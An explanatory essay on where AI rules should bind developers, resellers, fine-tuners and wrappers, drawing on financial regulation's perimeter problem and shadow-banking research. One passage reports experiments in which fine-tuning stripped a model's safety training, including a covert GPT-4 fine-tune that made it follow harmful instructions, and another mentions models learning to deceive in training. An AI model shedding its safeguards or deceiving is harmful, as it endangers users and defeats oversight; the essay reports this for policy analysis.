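# AI rules for developers and the companies that deploy their models: wrappers, resellers, fine-tuners and the regulatory perimeter

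## Who builds, resells and deploys AI models, and what a regulatory perimeter is

A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text and other data, that can do a wide range of tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract or answering a question about pensions. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. But many of the products through which people use these models come from other companies, which rent a model, resell access to it or train it a little further, and build their product on top. Many AI laws put their heaviest duties on the companies that do the original training, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for what the other companies build. Financial regulators have faced a similar problem for decades, because a firm that isn't a bank can do much of what a bank does.

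Far more companies modify other people's models than build frontier models themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten US firms at the frontier. Nobody has a good count of the companies that modify models, but Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, estimate that there are thousands and that the number is rising fast. Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models grew from just over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

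### One question and the companies it passes through

Suppose a worker opens an assistant in her employer's benefits app and asks whether she should cash in an old pension. Her employer bought the assistant from a start-up. The start-up's product is a wrapper, which adds its own instructions and perhaps some documents to her question and sends everything to another company's model. A fine-tuner has trained that model further on pension paperwork, and it runs in the data centres of a cloud reseller such as Amazon. The model's answer goes back through the wrapper to the app. The original model came from an upstream developer (a frontier developer, if its models are among the most capable).

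The chain behind a real product is often shorter than this, and one company can fill several roles in it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a large technology company that trains a model, builds it into a product and also uses that product. The EU's AI Act sorts all these companies into providers, who put a model or system on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Teichmann's main principle for dividing duties among them is that the more an actor controls how the AI works, the more responsibility it should carry for preventing harm. In the pension example, several companies each control something different.

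| | Can it see the conversation? | What can it change? | What can it switch off? | Does it know the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Sometimes, if it runs the model itself | The model's training and built-in refusals | Its supply to resellers and direct customers | Rarely |
| Cloud reseller | Yes, where it keeps logs | Filters around the model | A customer's access | It knows the account holder |
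| Fine-tuner | Only if it also runs the service | The model's behaviour, safety training included | Its own version | Rarely |
| Wrapper | Usually | Instructions, tools, choice of model | The product | Often, through a login |
| Business customer | Depends on its contract | Settings, and who may use the product | Its own users' access | Yes, often by name |
| End user | Her own part | Her questions | Only her own use | – |

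The first column depends heavily on contracts. If the start-up rents a model directly from OpenAI, the company by default logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some customers can get approval for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of those logs. Those customers are then responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models when it needs to investigate a severe risk.

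If the start-up rents through Bedrock, the model-rental service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, the developer sees none of the conversations. AWS's *Data protection* page explains that AWS copies the developer's software into accounts the developer cannot enter. The developer can still set conditions. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic requires customers who want Claude Fable 5 to agree to possible human review by AWS. An earlier version of that page offered a setting, compulsory for certain models, that let AWS pass conversations to the developer. AWS now treats it as a legacy setting and shares nothing. Developers disagree about how much data needs to be kept. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI testing a way to run safety checks without retaining business customers' data, while Anthropic holds that it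 needs logs to catch attacks spread over several requests.

When its systems flag possible abuse, AWS emails the account holder to ask about it and can suspend access if the answer is unsatisfactory or never comes, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. In the pension example, the email probably goes to the start-up. AWS has no particular reason to know that the worker exists, and if it suspends the account, it cuts off all of the start-up's users along with her.

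Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to change its behaviour typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and they collect experiments in which it undid a developer's safety work. In one, researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4, through OpenAI's own paid interface, until it acted on harmful instructions. In another, ordinary harmless training data weakened a model's safeguards by accident, so a fine-tuner may not notice that they have removed a refusal the upstream developer built in. There are few verified cases of real-world harm from such changes, though this may only be because the cause is hard to trace. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy that the developer can't log or shut off.

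### The perimeter and its three triggers

A regulatory perimeter is the line between the firms or activities that a rule covers and those it does not. The phrase comes from finance. In Britain, according to HM Treasury (2026), the perimeter "defines the financial services activities that require firms to be authorised" by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Government and Parliament set the perimeter, not the FCA.

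According to the FCA, someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude for help with a financial decision is not receiving regulated advice, and cannot turn to the Financial Ombudsman or the national compensation scheme if the answer is bad. A model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls inside the regulatory perimeter. The worker's legal position may therefore depend on which app she typed her pension question into, even if the same model wrote the same reply.

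A lawmaker who wants to cover AI has to pick some fact that brings a company inside the line. There are three main candidates. Applied to the pension assistant, they might read like this:

- An entity-based rule: "A company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research last year must publish a safety plan." This covers the upstream developer, and leaves out the start-up and almost any fine-tuner.
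- A rule with a model-based trigger: "Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations must test it for dangerous capabilities." This covers the developer because of the model it made. Whether it also covers the fine-tuner depends on how the law counts the extra training.
- An activity-based rule: "Anyone who offers software that gives personal pension advice must hold a licence." This covers the start-up, and perhaps the employer, whatever their size. The developer is outside unless it sells such a product itself.

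The figures in the first two come from real proposals. Ball and Ramakrishnan use $1 billion a year in their sample statute, and 10^26 operations was the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour the entity trigger, mostly because they see problems with the others. Training compute, the number of operations used in training, is a proxy for danger, and they think it is getting worse as one. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and that almost certainly fell below the threshold. Compute is also hard to define, because it is unclear whether to count failed training runs or the computing that produced artificial training data.

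They object to activity-based rules, which they call "use-based", partly because such rules can be too broad. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, defined a consequential decision so broadly that an employer might have needed a formal impact assessment to advertise a job on social media. Their stronger objection is that some worrying properties of a model, such as a tendency to deceive, arise in training, and the company that uses the model has little chance of detecting them.

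An entity trigger avoids both difficulties, but it does so by leaving most companies out. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and don't want entity-based rules to be the only kind of AI rule. The duties attached to an entity trigger can cover things that aren't properties of any model, like vetting staff or guarding trade secrets. A law might also pair a model-based trigger with entity-based duties, using a model's compute to decide which companies it covers and then regulating how those companies behave in general. Financial regulators have a more formal test for choosing between entity-based and activity-based rules, based on where the risk comes from.

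### Goodhart's boundary problem

The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that regulation which "actually bites" tends to penalise firms inside the regulatory perimeter relative to those just outside, and so drives business to firms outside it. He called this the boundary problem.

*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a set of proposals from the time of the 2008 financial crisis, contains a longer version of the argument. Roughly, the argument is that an effective rule stops a firm from doing what it would otherwise have chosen, which usually reduces its profit. Firms just outside the perimeter don't bear that cost, so they can offer better returns or lower prices, and customers move to them. The regulated firms respond by setting up affiliates outside the perimeter, as commercial banks did with off-balance-sheet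 funds before 2008. The risk moves with the business, to firms that regulators know less about and that may manage it worse. A good deal of lending has in fact moved outside bank rules in this way.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the rule must lower the profits of the firms it covers. If nobody is trying to get round a rule, it may be having no effect. Some rules even raise profits, by making customers trust the product or by keeping competitors out, so regulated firms have little reason to leave. Second, the outsider must sell a close substitute that customers will accept in place of the regulated product.

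This condition makes AI a less tidy case than banking. A wrapper is a customer of the developer whose model it rents, not a substitute for it, so if the developer has to pay for safety tests, it may well pass part of the cost on to the wrapper. Contract terms, like the review requirement on Bedrock, can also pass some duties down the chain. But the wrapper also competes with the developer's own chatbot, so a duty that fell only on the developer's consumer app, such as age checks, would favour the wrapper in the way Goodhart describes. For duties on training, the relevant substitute is a rival model slightly under the threshold. Financial rules that apply above a certain size already produce a cluster of activity just below it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect AI companies to have the same incentive to stay under a compute threshold. The substitute may also come from abroad. *Border problems*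 (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) treats the border between states as a second porous boundary, alongside the one between regulated and less regulated firms.

Movement across the regulatory perimeter isn't always a failure. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the big London office development, British bank regulators were relieved, because their job was to keep British banks from overstretching themselves. This defence works when a rule is meant to keep particular firms safe, but it is much weaker when the rule is meant to protect the public from something that a firm outside the perimeter can do just as easily. Lawmakers could abolish the perimeter only by regulating every firm alike or regulating none, and *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* treats neither as feasible.

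### Why lawmakers began upstream, and whom they left out

Upstream developers were still a sensible place to start. They are few enough for a regulator to know them all. They also have money, since developing a model as capable as GPT-4 costs around $100 million on a conservative estimate (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, *Global AI Governance*). And they can change the model itself, which matters if the danger arises during training. Caputo (2025) adds that large training runs use scarce resources which governments can track, and that the size of a run roughly predicts the model's capabilities, which gives officials some warning.

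According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, one of the few concrete proposals that industry and government have mostly agreed on is that the law should treat the most advanced systems as a distinct category. The US policy group ARI (2026) reports that by August 2026, three states had enacted safety laws for frontier developers, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law.

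These reasons are stronger in some cases than in others. Most countries have no frontier developer, and Hacker and colleagues point out that such a country may struggle to enforce rules against a company whose staff and assets are overseas, but can easily reach the local businesses that deploy the model. Caputo's own worry was that progress might come to depend less on large training runs, in which case governments would learn less from tracking them. Upstream developers also can't foresee everything that thousands of customers will do to their models, so Williams and colleagues would require them to guard against risky modifications, and would have governments be ready to regulate the modifiers directly where that isn't enough.

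A rule that starts upstream leaves out many companies, and it matters whether lawmakers intended this. A gap by design is one that they considered and accepted. For example, British rules cover loans under £25,000 to sole traders and small partnerships, but not loans to limited companies, because governments have long wanted to keep commercial lending largely unregulated. In a meeting recorded by HM Treasury (2025), a Treasury minister called the decision whether to regulate an activity "a finely balanced judgement". The $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute also creates a gap by design. They want the threshold high enough to spare start-ups the paperwork and let the government's few experts focus on the largest developers.

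An accidental gap appears when lawmakers didn't foresee a new product or a new use for an old one. If a two-person company that makes a wrapper falls outside a law about catastrophic risks from training, lawmakers presumably intended that. If the company's chatbot gives children dangerous advice and no other law applies, it is more likely that nobody thought about it.

Regulators may also choose to keep a gap that arose by accident. The FCA first raised the use of general-purpose chatbots for financial decisions in December 2025. In its perimeter report, it separates issues that call for a change to the perimeter from those that merely lie outside it, and it puts chatbots in the second group. For now the FCA is focusing on making sure consumers know which protections they lack. In April 2026 the Treasury minister and the head of the FCA agreed that HM Treasury and the FCA should work out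 together how AI is affecting the perimeter.

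## Stricter bank rules and the lenders outside them

After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators made banks hold more capital and supervised them more closely. Shadow banks, which lend but take no deposits, stayed outside most of the new rules. If Goodhart's boundary problem is real, business should have moved from banks to shadow banks. It did, but other things changed in those years too, including the arrival of online lending, so the shift alone doesn't show that the rules caused it. Two groups of economists have tried to isolate regulation's effect, one for home mortgages and the other for large corporate loans.

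### Mortgages

*Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017) counts any mortgage lender that takes no deposits as a shadow bank. Shadow banks made about 30% of new US home loans in 2007 and 50% in 2015, with most of the rise after 2011. Their share of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which go to people with weaker credit, rose from about 45% to 75%. Some of the growth came from "fintech" lenders such as Quicken Loans, whose applicants could get approval online without speaking to anyone. These lenders had about 3% of the whole market in 2007 and 12% in 2015.

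Comparing 2007 with 2015 can't separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of the new websites. But the rules hit some banks much harder than others, and each county has its own mix of banks. Suppose the banks in one county have to build up much more capital than the banks in another. If shadow banks then gain more market share in the first county, the extra gain is an estimate of the rules' effect. Anything that happened everywhere at once, like better websites or lower interest rates, affects both counties and cancels out in the comparison. Economists call this a difference-in-differences test.

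Buchak and colleagues ran it for four burdens that fell mainly on banks. One was a new restriction on banks' use of mortgage servicing rights to meet their capital requirements. A mortgage servicing right is the right to collect a borrower's payments in return for a fee. The last column below shows how much more shadow banks' market share rose between 2008 and 2015 in a county one standard deviation more exposed than another, which is roughly the gap between an average county and a clearly harder-hit one.

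| What tightened | Which counties count as most exposed | Extra rise in shadow banks' share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital requirements | Those whose banks raised their capital ratios most | 3.4 points |
| Treatment of mortgage servicing rights | Those whose banks leaned most on these rights as capital | 1.9 points |
| Lawsuits over mortgages | Those whose banks paid the largest settlements | 2.0 points |
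| Closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator with a lax reputation | Those where lenders under its supervision had made the most loans | 1.2 points |

Each of these effects is noticeable but modest compared with the average county's rise of about 20 points. Shadow banks also lent more in the exposed counties, so their share didn't rise merely because the banks had shrunk.

The timing is the most persuasive evidence. Two of the four changes have definite dates. Counties that had depended on the Office of Thrift Supervision diverged from the others in 2011, the year it closed, and counties whose banks held a lot of servicing rights did so in 2013, when the rule became final. Any other explanation would have to account for why the same counties diverged in those years.

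All four tests assume that the harder-hit counties would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. That assumption is weakest for capital requirements, because a bank's capital ratio also rises when it lends less for other reasons, such as weak local demand. Buchak and colleagues therefore used the capital banks lost between 2006 and 2008 to predict how much they would later have to rebuild, and the result held. But the banks that lost the most may also have been in the places with the worst housing busts, so some doubt remains.

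### Dividing the growth between regulation and technology

The county tests can't show how much of the national rise was due to regulation, because a rule that hit every county equally would not affect a comparison between counties. To estimate the total, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which banks, fintech lenders and ordinary shadow banks (the ones with human loan officers) compete for borrowers. A borrower picks a lender based on its interest rate, the quality of its service and her own taste. But if she picks a bank, it may not lend to her because it is short of capital or worried about being sued. The model represents this with a number, γ, that scales down a bank's chance of making the loan. It is set to 1 for 2008 and falls as regulation gets heavier.

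Nobody can observe γ, so it has to come from market shares. The formula is

log γ = log(s_b / s_n) + α(r_b − r_n) + q_n

where s_b and s_n are the market shares of a typical bank and a typical ordinary shadow bank, r_b and r_n are their interest rates, α is how much borrowers care about the rate, and q_n is the quality of the shadow bank's service compared with the bank's. As an illustration, suppose both charge the same rate and the bank made twice as many loans as the shadow bank in 2008. If the two make equally many loans in 2015, γ has fallen to one half.

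That conclusion depends on holding q_n at its 2008 value, which assumes that ordinary shadow banks got no better or worse at serving customers, relative to banks, over the following seven years. The model treats technology similarly. Fintech lenders and ordinary shadow banks face the same rules, so if fintech lenders gain on the others without cutting their rates, the model attributes this to better service.

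Buchak and colleagues then simulated the period with only one of the two forces. With tighter regulation but no improvement in fintech, shadow banks gained about 12 points of market share. With better fintech but no change in regulation, they gained only about 6, because fintech lenders took some business from non-fintech shadow banks as well as from banks. The paper's headline result is therefore that regulation accounts for about 60% of the total growth of roughly 20 points and technology for about 30%. About 2 points remain unexplained.

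The 60% estimate is much less secure than the county results, because it also captures anything else that put banks off mortgages or made ordinary shadow banks more attractive. It also counts lawsuits over banks' conduct before the crisis as regulation, though a lawmaker wouldn't normally include those among a new rule's effects. The timing does support the estimate. In the model, banks' ability to lend deteriorates substantially only after 2011, when the new rules were arriving and when the county tests also show shadow banks pulling ahead. Regulation seems to have been a large cause, but 60% is only a rough estimate of its share.

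Ordinary shadow banks charged only about 0.03 percentage points less than banks for a comparable loan, and fintech lenders charged about 0.13 points more. These prices don't quite fit the usual account of the boundary problem, in which firms outside the perimeter win customers by charging less. Buchak and colleagues conclude that the new rules mostly worked by stopping banks from making some loans at all, so a regulator who watched only for undercutting would have missed most of the shift in lending away from banks.

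### Corporate loans

Large companies often borrow through syndicated loans. Several lenders share each loan, and one of them, the lead arranger, organises it. US banking regulators keep a confidential register of syndicated loans of more than $20 million that at least three supervised institutions share. The register records who holds each piece at the end of every year. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) used it in *The Rise of Shadow Banking* to follow loans after they had left a bank, which is impossible with data that record only the original lenders.

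Nonbanks' share of syndicated term loans, which are paid out in full at the start, rose from about 20% in 1993 to about 70% in 2014. The fastest growth came between 2002 and 2006, so a good deal of this business had left the banks before regulators wrote the post-crisis rules. The main buyers at first were collateralised loan obligations, funds that pool corporate loans and sell investors claims on the repayments. Hedge funds and mutual funds became more important after 2008.

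Irani and colleagues compared banks that held pieces of the same loan in the same year, so the borrower's health and the loan's terms can't explain why one bank sold its piece and another kept its own. Banks with thinner capital were more likely to sell, especially when banks found it hard to raise money. Nonbanks also held more of a loan when the banks in its syndicate were short of capital.

Thinly capitalised banks might still differ in some other way, perhaps because they are worse run. Irani and colleagues therefore looked for a change in required capital that banks hadn't expected. Regulators from many countries had agreed on new capital standards, known as Basel III, in 2010, but the version US agencies proposed in June 2012 contained some surprises. For example, mortgage servicing rights could now count for at most 10% of a bank's common equity, down from 50%. The proposal left some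 banks further short of capital than others that had looked much like them.

The surprises mostly concerned real estate, so they gave a bank no direct reason to think worse of its corporate loans. Yet banks with larger shortfalls sold more of those loans in the following quarter. Each extra percentage point of shortfall raised the chance of selling a given piece of a loan by about 0.4 percentage points, when banks were selling about 2.5% of pieces a quarter. The nonbank share rose most in the syndicates that contained these banks. Irani and colleagues found no such pattern when they ran the same test on the quarter before the announcement. This is probably the cleanest evidence that a capital rule pushes lending to lenders outside the regulatory perimeter, although it covers only the first few months of the response.

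Some kinds of loan moved much more readily than others:

- **Term loans and credit lines.** When a bank sold a piece of a term loan, the buyer was a nonbank about 70% of the time. A credit line obliges the lender to hand over money whenever the company asks for it, and about 92% of the pieces of credit lines that banks sold went to other banks.
- **Large loans and small ones.** Nonbanks bought most of the large loans with many lenders. Banks bought a much bigger share of the small ones, where outsiders know less about the borrower.
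- **Troubled loans.** Banks have to hold more capital against a loan that is going bad. The link between thin capital and selling was more than four times as strong for loans that examiners had criticised as for sound ones.

Lead arrangers rarely sold their entire share of a loan, and when they did, the buyer was usually another bank. The loans that left the banks were mostly those a lender could hold without knowing the borrower well.

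### What happened to those loans in 2008

Irani and colleagues followed the loans in the register at the end of 2006 through the crisis. They separated nonbanks whose own investors or lenders can withdraw quickly, such as hedge funds and broker-dealers, from insurers and pension funds, which have more stable funding. By the end of 2008, about 66% of all the loans had disappeared from the register. A loan was about four percentage points more likely to have disappeared if the first group held ten percentage points more of it. The borrowers didn't replace the lost credit with other syndicated loans. A larger share held by insurers and pension funds had no such association.

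Prices followed the same pattern, falling further for loans in which fragile nonbanks held more. Among 116 loans with published prices, the average price fell by 8.8 percentage points between 2007 and 2008. During 2008, fragile nonbanks sold about 10% of their holdings. Insurers and pension funds sold 6.5% of theirs but bought twice as much as they sold.

These findings are associations, because nonbanks weren't assigned to loans at random and may have chosen loans that were going to suffer anyway. Irani and colleagues checked the publicly traded borrowers and found that those with more nonbank lenders were no weaker beforehand and performed no worse afterwards. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it can't rule out a hidden difference. The fragile group also held only 2% of the average loan, so a ten-point difference is large. All these loans predate Basel III, so the 2008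 results can't show how the loans that moved in 2012 would have fared in a crisis.

Even so, hedge funds and pension funds behaved very differently, although both are outside the bank rules. A count of how much business has crossed the perimeter would not show this difference. It mattered to the companies that had borrowed because some of the new lenders could be forced to withdraw and others could not.

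### What the shadow banks couldn't replace

A bank can fund a mortgage with deposits and keep the loan for thirty years. A shadow bank has no deposits, so it generally has to sell the loan soon after making it. The main buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US government-sponsored companies that support home lending. They buy only "conforming" mortgages, which must be below a certain size. Larger ones, called jumbo mortgages, became hard to sell after private buyers disappeared in the crisis, so the lender usually has to keep them.

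Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied where mortgage lending stops shifting from banks to shadow banks. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* reports that shadow banks gained about 25 points of market share in conforming loans between 2008 and 2015. They gained none in jumbo loans, which exceed the size limit for conforming loans, and banks kept well over 80% of that market. The banks' share jumps by 25 points exactly at the limit, whereas it would climb gradually with loan size if rich borrowers simply preferred banks. Banks with plenty of capital also gain share there relative to banks with less, although both face the same rules, which suggests that the ability to hold the loan explains the difference.

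Banks also changed their own behaviour. A bank short of capital can keep making mortgages and sell them, much as a shadow bank does. In the 2020 paper's simulation of the American market, raising capital requirements to 9% cuts the loans that banks keep by two thirds, but banks' total lending falls by only 9.5%. Shadow banks make up most of that drop, and total mortgage lending falls by 2.5%. The largest response to the rule therefore takes place inside the regulatory perimeter. Buchak and colleagues expect a country without a large market for selling mortgages, such as Britain, to lose considerably more lending.

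Having to sell their loans also made shadow banks dependent on the government. Before the crisis, they sold many of their riskier loans to private investors. When those investors stopped buying in 2007, lenders such as Countrywide and New Century couldn't fund themselves, and many shadow banks went bankrupt or were taken over by banks. The survivors turned to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought about 30% of shadow banks' loans in 2007 and nearly half in 2015. By then, almost 80% of the loans fintech lenders made had some form of government guarantee.

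Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set conditions on the loans they buy. They limit the size of each loan, charge insurance fees that depend on the borrower's credit score and deposit, and can sue a lender that misdescribes a loan. A shadow bank has to meet those conditions to stay in business, even though no bank supervisor examines it. The 2020 model gives an idea of how much shadow banks depend on the two companies. If the financing costs of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac rose by one percentage point, shadow banks would lend about $300 billion less, and banks would lend $53 billion more.

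Banks have some power over shadow banks too, since many shadow banks rely on bank credit to fund their loans until they can sell them. Irani and colleagues note that this credit comes with conditions, and that a bank may refuse to renew it. A supervisor could in principle use the banks to influence firms it doesn't regulate. But this lending can also return risk to the banks. Irani and colleagues cite research finding that when US supervisors told banks to tighten their standards for corporate lending, nonbanks took over some of the business, possibly with money they had borrowed from banks.

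### How large nonbank finance is now

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, measures nonbank finance every year. According to its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025), nonbanks held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets. Banks held 38%, and central banks and public institutions held most of the rest. Nonbank assets grew by 9.4% that year, twice as fast as bank assets.

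The 51% includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary share funds, which do little that a bank would otherwise do, and much of the growth in 2024 came from rising share prices, so the figure doesn't measure how much business has fled bank rules. Banks still hold 81% of all loans. The FSB has a narrower measure for nonbanks whose lending could cause the kind of trouble that banks cause, for example because their investors can all withdraw at once. These nonbanks hold $76.3 trillion, about 15% of financial assets, and that amount grew by 12.7%. The FSB warns that this measure may still overstate the danger, because it doesn't account for safeguards already in place.

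Regulators also see less of what happens outside the perimeter. The FSB asked its members about private credit, in which funds and other nonbanks lend to companies on privately negotiated terms. The members had no common definition, and those that could supply figures reported a total of about $0.5 trillion. Commercial estimates are between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Some countries sent no data, which explains part of the gap.

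Losses at firms outside the perimeter can still spread to banks. Archegos, a private investment firm that collapsed in 2021, had used contracts with several large banks to make huge bets on a few companies' shares. Each bank could see its own contracts but knew little about the total, and when the share prices fell, several of the banks lost heavily.

### Where AI companies differ

A wrapper remains a customer of the upstream developer, whereas a homebuyer who borrows from a shadow bank no longer needs a bank. Any safety training or testing the law required of the developer would therefore also benefit the wrapper's users. Growth in shadow banks was evidence that lending was escaping capital rules, but growth in wrappers isn't evidence that AI is escaping rules on training. If a rule bound only the developer's own app, the developer might do what the banks did and sell more of its output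 through other firms.

A wrapper does, however, depend on its developer much as a mortgage lender depends on Fannie Mae to buy its loans. A regulator can use the developer's power over wrappers to influence them indirectly, but this influence is weaker than in mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have government backing and dominate their market, while an AI developer is a private company that earns money from each wrapper. A wrapper that dislikes one developer's terms can also often switch to another's model.

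A fine-tuner that has downloaded a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer and can offer customers a replacement for the developer's own service. Shadow banks had no equivalent option. Banks kept the jumbo market because their deposits were scarce and outsiders couldn't copy them. In AI, the scarce resource is a capable model, and it stops being scarce once someone publishes the weights. The fine-tuner still needs hardware, which it may rent from a cloud company, and it will need a new model when the old one falls behind. Until then, a rule that binds only the original developer does very little to constrain the fine-tuner.

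The mortgage and corporate loan studies were possible only because the government already kept records on lenders inside and outside the perimeter. US law requires most mortgage lenders, including nonbanks, to report their loans, and the corporate loan register names the nonbanks in a syndicate because the banks that run syndicates have to disclose them. There is no comparable record of who has modified which AI model and what they use it for. A cloud company could perhaps supply part of one, as lead banks do, but its records would not cover anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

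## How financial regulators choose between regulating firms and regulating activities

A single rule for all nonbank lending would treat hedge funds and pension funds alike, even though they behaved very differently in 2008. Regulators therefore have to choose between writing rules for nonbank lending and writing rules for the firms that do it.

In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) argue that much of the debate over whether to regulate firms or activities has suffered from loose definitions. All three were economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. They define an activity-based rule as one that constrains a single activity on its own. A cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house is activity-based, because officials can set it by looking only at mortgages. An entity-based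 rule constrains a combination of activities within a firm. A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based, because it limits how much the bank may lend given how it funds itself.

These definitions classify a rule by what it constrains, not by which firms it binds. Borio and colleagues call a mortgage cap activity-based even if it binds only banks in practice, though they note that this leaves room for regulatory arbitrage. Similarly, an AI law that applied only to companies above a certain size, and required only that they label generated images, would have an entity-based trigger and an activity-based constraint.

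### Where the failure starts

Borio and colleagues choose between regulating activities and regulating firms by working out whether failure would start with the activity or with the firms. An activity rule is better if the activity can fail while the firms doing it survive, and if a rule can restrain the activity effectively regardless of what else those firms do. An entity rule is better if the firms' failure would cause the activity to fail.

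A bank with £100 million of loans might fund them with £92 million of deposits and £8 million of its shareholders' money. If £10 million of the loans go bad, the bank can't repay all its depositors. Even if the loans are sound, too many depositors may want their money at once, and the bank can't demand early repayment of a thirty-year mortgage to pay them. A lender that used only its shareholders' money could make the same loans without either problem. The danger comes from combining deposits with long-term lending, and if the bank fails, its lending stops too. So an entity rule, such as a capital requirement, is the better choice under the test.

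An investment fund that holds corporate bonds and lets investors withdraw on any day has a similar weakness, because it may not be able to sell the bonds quickly enough. Regulators often require such funds to hold a minimum amount of assets that are easy to sell. Borio and colleagues point out that this is an entity rule, much like the ones for banks, even though the Financial Stability Board describes its approach to asset management as activity-based.

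But that rule mainly protects the fund's own investors. In a panic, funds trying to meet their requirements may hoard cash or sell bonds, which makes prices fall further. In principle, the bond market could stop working without a single fund failing, and under the test, an activity rule is the better fit for that danger. An example would be a limit on fund withdrawals that took effect when the whole market was in trouble.

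A rule of the right type can still be a bad rule. Under one activity rule, derivatives traders have to put up collateral, called margin, against possible losses. Regulators usually base the requirement on recent market swings. In March 2020 the rule led each firm to protect its own cash, which Borio and colleagues say can damage derivatives trading as a whole.

The test also doesn't always give a clear answer. Borio and colleagues define "failure" to include both insolvency and any disruption to a firm's functioning that could affect financial stability. A fund forced to sell its bonds quickly is arguably disrupted, and then it is hard to say whether the fund or the market failed first. Borio and colleagues recommend using both kinds of rule where each can make up for the other's weaknesses, as mortgage caps and bank capital requirements do.

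In AI, the second condition for an activity rule may matter most. Someone who gets bad pension advice from a chatbot suffers the same loss whichever company made the chatbot, and a regulator can judge the advice without knowing much about that company. The condition is harder to meet for the kind of deception that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan, which a model learns before the deploying company is involved.

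### What each kind of rule misses

In 2014 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) drew a grid of three types of firm and four types of activity to show how business can escape each kind of rule. Suppose the rows are banks, investment funds and technology companies, and one column is consumer lending. An entity rule for banks covers the whole bank row, while an activity rule for consumer lending covers that whole column, whichever firm does the lending.

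If consumer lending moves from banks to technology companies, as American mortgages moved to shadow banks, a rule on lending still applies but a rule on banks doesn't. But a firm can also switch to a different activity with much the same economic result. For example, a company might stop making loans and let customers pay for a sofa in instalments instead. The customers still owe money, but the lending rule doesn't apply if it doesn't cover instalments. A law on AI therapy would have the same weakness if a company could avoid it by selling the same chatbot as a "wellness companion".

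The IMF concluded that effective regulation of shadow banking must cover both firms and activities. But in a twelve-box grid of firms and activities, one row and one column together cover only six boxes, so a regulator still has to watch the other six.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, applied similar reasoning to lending in *A system-wide approach to macroprudential policy* (2024). Long-term lending can leave a bank short of cash, but this matters less for a lender whose own funding is long-term, so the ESRB would address this risk with separate rules for each type of firm. A credit boom, by contrast, can push up house prices and debts whoever makes the loans, and if regulators restrain only the banks, the lending may move to other lenders. The ESRB adds that studying an activity across the whole system can help officials find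 firms that do it outside the regulatory perimeter.

### "Same activity, same regulation"

When technology companies began to offer payments and loans, banks complained that their new competitors had lighter rules. A bank's payments subsidiary usually has to meet safety requirements that don't apply to a nonbank offering the same service. Banks and other financial firms proposed a principle of "same activity, same regulation", and some regulators took it up for a different reason, to stop firms outside the perimeter from doing regulated business. The principle is attractive because it would remove the advantage that Goodhart's boundary problem depends on.

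In *Regulating fintech*, a speech to a European Parliament working group, Fernando Restoy (2021), then chair of the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, argued against making activity-based regulation the general approach. He accepted it for consumer protection and money laundering, where he saw no good reason to treat providers differently, but rejected it for financial stability and competition. Two lenders may make identical loans, but if one funds them with deposits and the other with its own money, they create different risks for everyone else. He thought equal treatment of competitors was a worthwhile aim, but that it shouldn't override the rules' purposes.

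He also thought that most of what the principle required was already in place. Technology companies that offer payments or manage wealth generally hold licences to do so, and the consumer protection rules that come with a licence apply to them as they do to banks. The more plausible complaint was that supervisors seemed to enforce the same rules more strictly against banks.

Restoy worried about the lack of rules covering a technology company as a whole. If a company runs a payments service and also rents computing to banks, one breakdown could disrupt both, and a rule on payments alone would not address that risk. He therefore wanted more entity-based rules for large technology companies, and praised China for pushing Ant Group and Tencent to become financial holding companies, because regulators could then supervise all of each company's businesses together.

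*Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues, 2022), which Restoy co-wrote, sets out two ways to do this. It explains that existing rules bind the subsidiary that holds a financial licence, while a technology group's subsidiaries may all rely on the same data and computer systems. Regulators could make the group separate its financial business from the rest and restrict what the two sides share. Or they could create a new legal category for such groups and put duties on the parent company too. Those duties would mostly concern governance, conduct and keeping services running, and would not usually include bank-style capital requirements. Ehrentraud and colleagues admit that such rules would be hard to design, partly because these groups operate in many countries.

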